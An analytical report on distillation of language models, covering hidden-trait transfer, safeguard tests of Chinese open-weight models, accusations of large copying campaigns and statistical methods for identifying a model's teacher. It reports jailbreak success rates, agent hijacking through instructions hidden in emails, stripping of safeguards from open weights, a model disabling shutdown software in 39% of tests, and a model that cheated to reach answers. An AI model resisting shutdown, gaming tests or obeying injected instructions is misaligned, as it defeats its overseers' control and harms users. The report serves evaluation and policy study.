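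The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Cloud's team also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It occurred mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model. A simplified calculation shows why sharing a base model matters.

Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change **d** in its weights. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about **Jd**, where **J** is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

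Δ = *η* **J**ᵀ**Jd**,

where *η* is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is **d**·Δ = *η*|**Jd**|², which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore never move against the change that gave the teacher its trait, even if the input is only a list of numbers. If the two models start with different weights, they have different derivatives, and this reasoning no longer applies.

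*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the transfer of hidden traits from teacher to student to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the paper is right, a company that trains all of a student's weights has less reason to expect the student to pick up hidden traits.

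Companies that copy each other's models usually start from different base models. Claude's caution and any hidden faults it has are therefore unlikely to pass to a DeepSeek or Moonshot model trained on Claude's answers about code. That model can still learn whatever the answers openly show, such as tone or an occasional refusal.

Hidden traits are a greater concern among the many models that developers build on the same open-weight base. Suppose one developer weakens the refusals of a Qwen model and another uses that model's harmless answers to train a second Qwen model. The weakened refusals could pass to the second model even if its developer checks every answer. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) sets out to measure this transfer by weakening a teacher model's refusals in controlled amounts. It notes that evaluations of distilled models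 usually test skills and not such traits.

### Safeguards in released models

Official evaluators have tested the safeguards of several Chinese open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using DeepSeek's service, so any filters on that service did not affect the results.

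In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber tasks. Irregular, a private evaluator, later tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

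| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Answered 94%, compared with 8% for American models |
| GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-development tasks | Refused none |
| Kimi K3 | Exploit development and a simulated attack on a company network | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
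| GLM-5.3 | 13 simulated attack scenarios | Refused none |

GLM-5.2 recognised requests that stated a malicious purpose but helped with the same kind of work when no such purpose was stated. Security researchers also develop exploits to test defences, so refusing isn't always right. GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, where it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

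CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched on, including any specialised classifiers, and the Chinese models with only the safeguards in their weights. The comparison therefore reflects what a user gets from each, but the gap doesn't measure how much better the American models themselves are at refusing.

CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the result. NIST's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying "American AI dominates". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that wants the United States to weaken China's AI developers, calls the safeguards of Chinese models consistently weak. That claim goes further than CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which were mixed.

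These tests provide little evidence about whether copying caused the weaknesses. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying, but not Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models in CAISI's comparison, which included models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. This fits the idea that copying weakens safeguards, but Z.ai may instead have put more work into safety.

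It is also unclear how much DeepSeek's models learned from American ones. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not intentionally add synthetic data from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining. This denial does not cover later training, when developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

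According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training carries over to someone who downloads the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model.

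Outsiders often can't tell what safety testing other Chinese developers have done. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases. Companies may have tested the others privately, and the review includes no comparable figure for American developers.

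A company accused of copying can also improve its models' safeguards from one version to the next. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports on 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. The model did better than earlier V4 models on several tests, including ones that gave it access to potentially dangerous tools. It still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when warned of a shutdown, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

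By November 2026, some developers were reducing the dangerous abilities themselves. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber skills after Beijing proposed restrictions on exporting them. The second premise therefore fits some releases better than others, and whether it holds depends more on developers' choices and the rules they face than on distillation.

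### Dangerous skills from harmless answers

If a teacher model's safeguards work, a copier receives few dangerous answers to train on, so any dangerous skills the copy learns from the teacher would have to come from harmless answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers can raise their dangerous abilities.

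Even so, a copied model may fall well short of its teacher. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5. It achieved the most severe kind of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. This is plausible, since students usually score below their teachers and a teacher's safeguards block its most dangerous answers. But Moonshot may also have had less computing power or worse training data.

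Dangerous skills can also spread without copying. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs of one test, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected organisations, so Z.ai probably had little chance to train on its answers. GLM-5.3 could have learned general coding skills from other models, but at least some of its hacking ability probably came from Z.ai's own training.

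### Removing safeguards from open weights

Anthropic's warning combines two risks, that safeguards are lost during copying and that they are removed after release. The second applies to any open-weight model, copied or not. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 as released refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but only 6% of the time after Anthropic altered its weights.

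*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of these tests, reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits from this comparison, but CAISI treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse open-weight models. Users can alter OpenAI's gpt-oss in the same way.

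Whether the safeguards survived copying may therefore matter little to someone determined to misuse an open-weight model. It matters more for people who use the model as released, and for customers of a company that copies a model but keeps the weights private. Those customers can't alter the weights, so the company's safeguards still constrain them.

Copying could also weaken protections that users want to keep. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that a model working for someone else will follow them. NIST reports that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models, and that hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment. An agent's owner has no reason to remove its resistance to hijacking, so any weakness in that resistance comes from how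 the developer built the model. CAISI's best publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, so developers can build this protection into open-weight models.

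## Reported campaigns against commercial models

Evidence about who has copied commercial language models comes mostly from the companies that sell them. A provider can tell from its logs that thousands of accounts are working together, but outsiders can't read those logs. American companies published several reports of such copying in 2026, and in nearly all of them they accused Chinese developers.

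On 12 February, OpenAI wrote to the US House Select Committee on China about DeepSeek. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its models, and on 10 June it accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Anthropic gave figures for five companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) on 10 September.

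| Accuser | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | DeepSeek | Year to February 2026 | No count reported | No count reported | Data for training R1's successor |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across all three companies | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
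| | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | | Coding, tool use |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning |
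| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |
| | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, cyber skills |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding, grading |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Since at least late 2024 | "Millions" | Not given | Reasoning, coding, agents, specialised tasks |

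Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them from Alibaba. The totals don't reliably show which campaigns were most intense, because some cover three months and others two or three weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, with 12.1 million in 14 days. Moonshot had a larger total but averaged about 250,000 a day.

### The February reports

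According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said in its memo that it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" getting round its access restrictions, including through third-party services that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, adds that OpenAI blamed unauthorised resellers of its services.

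OpenAI had begun raising its concerns privately a year earlier, soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In the memo, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek was still collecting outputs and had found new ways to hide it. If OpenAI identified the employees correctly, their requests are stronger evidence than traffic from an unknown Chinese customer. But the evidence links people to requests and doesn't show which DeepSeek model, if any, was trained on the replies.

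Google's Threat Intelligence Group also published a report on distillation that month, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Google, Anthropic and xAI have all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, according to Mahmood's testimony to the House committee, which cites Google's report among others.

Anthropic was the first of these companies to break down its accusations by developer and number of exchanges. In February it accused three companies. DeepSeek, the best known of them, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly 80%. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It linked MiniMax to the activity through technical details of the traffic and checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans.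 Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their services.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The speed alone is weak evidence of copying, because an ordinary business might also switch quickly to a better model.

A single request is also weak evidence of copying. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company with a data-analysis product built on Claude would also send one template many times, but it would have less reason to spread the requests over hundreds of accounts. The coordination is therefore better evidence of copying than the repetition.

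### Two totals for Alibaba

Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba is about five times its June figure. In its June letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The September total of 151 million covers May to July, and Anthropic does not explain how it relates to the earlier one.

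The two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding the totals would probably count millions of exchanges twice. Whether they are consistent takes some arithmetic:

1. The June figure covers 45 days and averages 640,000 exchanges a day.
2. If the traffic was steady, about 23 million of those exchanges fell within the 36 days of overlap.
3. That leaves 128 million of the September total for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.3 million a day.
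4. Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

Both figures can therefore be right, but only if Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after early June and stayed fairly close to its peak for eight weeks. This would mean the campaign grew most after Anthropic had detected it, and continued after the press reported the accusation in late June. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found exchanges from May and early June that it had missed. It says Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, and the June count may have left out part of one pool. Anthropic may also have changed what it counted. In its September account, Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and engineering, but doesn't make clear whether the 151 million includes this work.

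The account numbers are harder to compare. The June letter mentions about 25,000 accounts, which works out to roughly 26 exchanges per account per day. At the peak described in the September report, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, an average of up to about 860 each. The September report does not give the size of the second pool, so it is unclear whether the 25,000 accounts in the letter are the same ones.

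Anthropic also found that some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies bought access through the same resellers. To produce a total for each company, Anthropic had to decide which company sent each request through a shared account, and it gives no margin of error for those decisions.

### Where the answers came from

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so most of the accused companies reached it through resellers. These businesses, known in the trade as "transfer stations", buy or open accounts in bulk and sell access to them. In February, Anthropic described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers.

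A developer can also buy answers that someone else has already collected. According to Anthropic, some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought this way. MiniMax allegedly set up a reseller through a shell company. That reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect conversations. Anthropic gives no exchange counts for either company in September. A provider's logs would show the original customer's requests but not the later sale, so its totals could miss this kind of copying entirely.

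Anthropic alleges that some companies passed their own customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days from people who thought they were using Kimi, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It says DeepSeek did the same with selected users of certain programming tools. It also says Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then sent the saved conversations to Claude to produce training data.

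As a result, customers' confidential information went to Anthropic. One relayed request contained surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic believes to be connected to the Chinese military, and others contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. If Anthropic's claim is correct, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during those days may have been testing Claude, which also affects comparisons between the models. People who ran Kimi's published weights on their own machines would not have been affected.

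### What the exchanges were for

Many of the exchanges in these totals probably never became training examples, though such use can still help a company a lot. Anthropic says that Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning and used the results for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But it also says that Alibaba's developers used Claude to build practice environments for reinforcement learning and to study new model architectures. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for in-house software work.

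Z.ai used Claude largely to process data it already had. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June in which Claude cleaned up reasoning traces that Z.ai had collected earlier. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges from those ten days to Z.ai, most of them for cleaning. One reasoning trace could therefore account for two or more exchanges, since Z.ai first collected it and then had Claude clean it. Z.ai also had Claude grade other models' answers, filter training data and write new tasks.

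Z.ai's campaign before the release of GLM-5.3 may help explain how that model became so good at hacking. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers used public records of software flaws to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. They first tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then collected solutions from the best model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them.

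If this is right, GLM-5.3 may have gotten some of its hacking ability from the other company's model, even though Z.ai had no access to Mythos. The account also makes Anthropic look good, since Z.ai's employees reportedly preferred a competitor's model because they thought its safeguards were weaker. But they reportedly preferred Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 for the same reason.

### From a count to a gain

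The size of these campaigns is a poor measure of how much they improved a model. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 reasoning traces improved the model nearly as much as 59,000 did. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February could therefore have greatly improved one skill, and 151 million exchanges could have brought much less than a thousand times the benefit. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which also supports its claim that copying works.

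Anthropic's evidence is strongest on what the accounts asked for and when, and weaker on who was behind them. It is weakest on what the resulting models learned, because Anthropic, unlike Alibaba, can't find out which answers Alibaba kept, which Qwen model it trained on them, or how Qwen would have performed without them.

Anthropic also has a lot to gain from its accusations. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the company was valued at $965 billion and had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing the same month as the letter. In the letter, Anthropic asked for penalties on companies that distil American models, clearer antitrust rules so that American developers could share information, and continued limits on chip exports to China. It had argued in February that distillation gives the false impression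 that export controls don't work.

The IPO also gives Anthropic a reason to play the problem down. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well the company can defend its lead, and investors may pay less for a product that competitors can copy. False accusations would also be risky, because Anthropic named large companies and gave dates and numbers that they could dispute. Alibaba was suing the Pentagon that same month for listing it as a Chinese military company, so it was willing to contest American accusations, but it had no comment on Anthropic's.

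These considerations make it unlikely that the provider invented the campaigns. They are weaker evidence against inflated counts or mistaken attribution, which an independent auditor with access to the logs could check for. Researchers can also run statistical tests on the accused companies' models without the provider's logs.

### The joint advisory and its dates

The US government had taken up the companies' complaint before the advisory appeared. In a memo published on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Kratsios thinks the copiers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models but can sell something similar for less, according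 to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued distilled models may not keep up as providers get better at blocking the practice.

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI go further, concluding from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. This doesn't follow, because a company can send a huge number of requests and still owe most of its progress to its own work. The agencies are more careful about the Chinese government's role. They say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of saying that Beijing directed them. Kundu reports that Anthropic had accused the Chinese government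 of complicity in June.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve models to train "their R1 and V3 models", but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those twelve models existed.

| Models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek | Released | Available before R1? | Available by the end of June 2025? |
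|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the names of any OpenAI models. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

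The original R1 therefore cannot have learned from any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list. The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025 and released new models under the V3 name later that year, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to some of those. In that case, the advisory's end date is wrong and should be late 2025.

This correction doesn't help the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models on the list that were certainly available when DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek may have trained V3 on answers from those two models, but most of the list is irrelevant to the $5.6 million.

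The list for Moonshot raises different problems. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, so Moonshot could run it on its own machines without a reseller or false account. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Two days later, Anthropic reported that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is Z.ai's.

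Moonshot would have had little time to use Fable 5. According to Kundu, the Commerce Department restricted the model two days after Anthropic's June letter, and Anthropic withdrew it from public use worldwide. British and American evaluators were already testing Kimi K3 in July. The agencies may know of transcripts that Moonshot obtained elsewhere, but their entry for the company lists only the models and skills, not how they traced the data.

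By mid-2026, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to the advisory as summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This partly matches Anthropic's report, which describes Z.ai collecting reasoning from Opus 4.8.

Five of the six companies in the advisory also appear in Anthropic's reports, but the two accounts may not be independent. Anthropic says it passes technical evidence to the authorities, and The Next Web reports that the April memo committed the government to share intelligence with American developers, so both accounts may draw on the same logs. At least some of the advisory's material probably came from a source other than Anthropic, because the agencies accuse StepFun, which Anthropic does not, and date Alibaba's distillation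 to late 2025, several months before the campaigns Anthropic describes. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies do not.

### Chinese papers and patents

A Reuters review published on 17 November 2026 relies on a different kind of evidence. Its reporters read more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the review, describes several projects in which Chinese researchers reported training on the outputs of American models:

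| Date of paper | Researchers | American models used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o mini | Further training of Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Training smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese |
| February 2026 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company | GPT-4o | Training a smaller model to plan how several AI agents divide up programming work |

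In the first project, the researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In the second project, Alibaba's researchers refined and scored the answers before training on them.

Anyone can check these papers, and the researchers had no obvious reason to falsely claim that they used American models. The papers show that the practice was open and fairly ordinary in Chinese research. A former Alibaba engineer explained it to Reuters in economic terms, saying that a team short of computing power can get an American model's answer to a hard question once and reuse it many times.

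The papers contain much less information about the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe. The first project used 10,750 examples, while Anthropic counted millions of exchanges a day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign. Research groups usually publish their methods, but a company training its main commercial model on Claude outputs obtained through fraudulent accounts would be unlikely to report it. The review therefore can't show whether the largest campaigns took place, and a company's absence from the documents doesn't prove that it ran no such campaign.

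The government documents encourage distillation in general without telling companies to use American models. In January 2026, for example, eight Chinese agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses. Companies can follow it by distilling a Chinese model. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their output begins.

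### Denials and counter-claims

The Chinese government has responded to most of the accusations. In April its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that after the September advisory, the embassy called the American complaints an attack on China's progress in AI, and Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the progress reflected China's own scientific strength. Neither statement addresses the specific accounts, dates or models in the accusations.

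Chinese regulators gave a less absolute response in private, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. When American officials raised the issue with them in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. This account comes from the American side of the dispute, and the Chinese regulator that Reuters approached did not respond.

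The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek's earlier statement about OpenAI's outputs in its pretraining data comes closest to a specific denial, but it doesn't cover other American companies' models. Silence is weak evidence either way, since lawyers often advise companies facing possible sanctions to say nothing.

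Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one cause of the companies' progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A US official, however, called it the main reason the gap with American models had narrowed.

ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the United States had itself "extensively distilled Chinese models". Some American teams have done so publicly. A group at Berkeley trained Sky-T1 on the outputs of Alibaba's QwQ, and the Californian company Bespoke Labs trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

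The examples support the Chinese position that training on a competitor's outputs is common practice, but they don't resolve the complaint about access. Alibaba and DeepSeek had published the weights of QwQ and R1, so the American teams could run those models openly without a false account or a reseller. Anthropic objects that its competitors used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from a service it doesn't offer in China, under terms that forbid training competing models without permission.

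## Tracing a released model back to its teacher

Once a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can look for traces of a teacher without seeing any provider's logs. The simplest trace is a wrong answer about who made the model. If a Qwen model answers "Anthropic", its developers may have trained it on Claude's answers.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, searched for such slips. They asked models questions such as which company had developed them, using jailbreak prompts that a program refined over several rounds. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the answers were false. DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus gave suspicious answers most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

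A model can pick up another chatbot's name innocently. The public web now holds a lot of text written by chatbots, some of it with their names attached, and a developer who trains on web pages will collect it without querying anyone. DeepSeek has given this explanation for the OpenAI text in its pretraining data. The results of Lee and colleagues fit it too. Qwen2.5-7B took on another identity in 21% of attempts after pretraining alone, and in 0.1% after Alibaba trained it to follow instructions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 29% and 8%. If the names had come mainly from a teacher's answers in the later training, these rates should have risen.

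A developer can also remove evidence of a model's teacher. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text from GPT models, yet Phi-4 did not have the highest score and mostly named Microsoft as its maker. A model naming the wrong maker is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not much evidence on its own.

Turns of phrase are similarly weak evidence. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of 200 mathematics answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all its answers. But people write these phrases too, and a copier can delete them or prompt the teacher to answer in another format.

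### Similar answers and similar sentences

Lee and colleagues also measured similarity across whole answers. A language model rated how similar each tested model's answers were to GPT-4o's, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, close to the 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63.

A second comparison shows that such scores prove little. On mathematics problems, the six small models that DeepSeek openly trained on R1's outputs scored between 3.2 and 3.8 for similarity to R1. R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, higher than a later version of o1, which scored 4.50. So R1 was rated more similar to o1-preview than R1's known students were to R1. R1 may have learned from OpenAI's model, but good solutions to the same problem also tend to resemble each other, and the score can't distinguish between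 these explanations.

In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's sentence structure. They trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five open models. Comparing the students' words with each teacher's did barely better than chance. They then replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "the small dog barked" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb, and collected the most common sequences of four parts of speech. A simple classifier using these sequences picked the right teacher between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the data set, compared with 20% for guessing.

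That is a real signal, but anyone who relied on it to accuse a company would name the wrong one at least three times in ten. The classifier also has to choose one of the five candidates, even if the student learned from a sixth model or from none. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that teachers trained on the same data may produce similar patterns in their output.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

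Rawat and colleagues get much better results by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how probable the suspect and the earlier version find them. If ℓ is a model's average value of −ln(probability) per token, the score for a teacher's answer *y* is

score = ℓ(earlier version, *y*) − ℓ(suspect, *y*).

A high score means the suspect model predicts the teacher's text better than its earlier version did. Suppose ℓ for teacher A's answers fell from 0.90 to 0.60, and ℓ for teacher B's fell from 0.50 to 0.45. The suspect still predicts B's text better than A's, perhaps because B's writing is plainer. But the scores are 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

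The researchers tested this on 19 students they had trained, with four candidate teachers. The method picked the right teacher for all 19, while the suspect's probabilities alone identified it for two. In one series of tests, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also correctly picked R1 from ten candidates for seven released models known to have learned from R1.

Those tests assumed that the real teacher was on the list. In practice an investigator has to decide whether any candidate taught the model. Rawat and colleagues make that decision from the gap between the two highest scores, which must exceed a threshold set on models whose history is known. The results depend on which models those are:

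| Models tested | Threshold set on | Teacher detected | False detections with the teacher off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experimental students | Other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| 19 experimental students | Students of other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| 7 released students of R1 | The other six | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The middle row applies to someone investigating a new commercial teacher. Suppose they test 100 models, of which 20 learned from a candidate on the list and 80 from some other model. At that row's rates, they would correctly detect about 14 and falsely accuse about 21, so three in five accusations would be wrong. The rates come from only three teachers and could easily differ for others.

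The method also requires that the suspect's weights be public, or that its interface return probabilities for text the investigator supplies. The earlier version must be a good match. When the researchers compared a Llama student with a version that had not been trained to follow instructions, they could no longer identify gpt-oss-120b as its teacher. When they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they identified the teacher for none of the seven released models. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' raw reasoning, so the companies can run this test more reliably than an outsider can.

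### Results for R1 and QwQ

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to released models with a disputed or unknown history, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In their September advisory, the American agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 with distilled data.

For QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, the earlier model was Alibaba's November 2024 preview version. R1, which came out between the two, ranked well ahead of the other candidate teachers. Alibaba may therefore have trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs, which it could obtain openly. A statistical match can't show whether a copier had permission.

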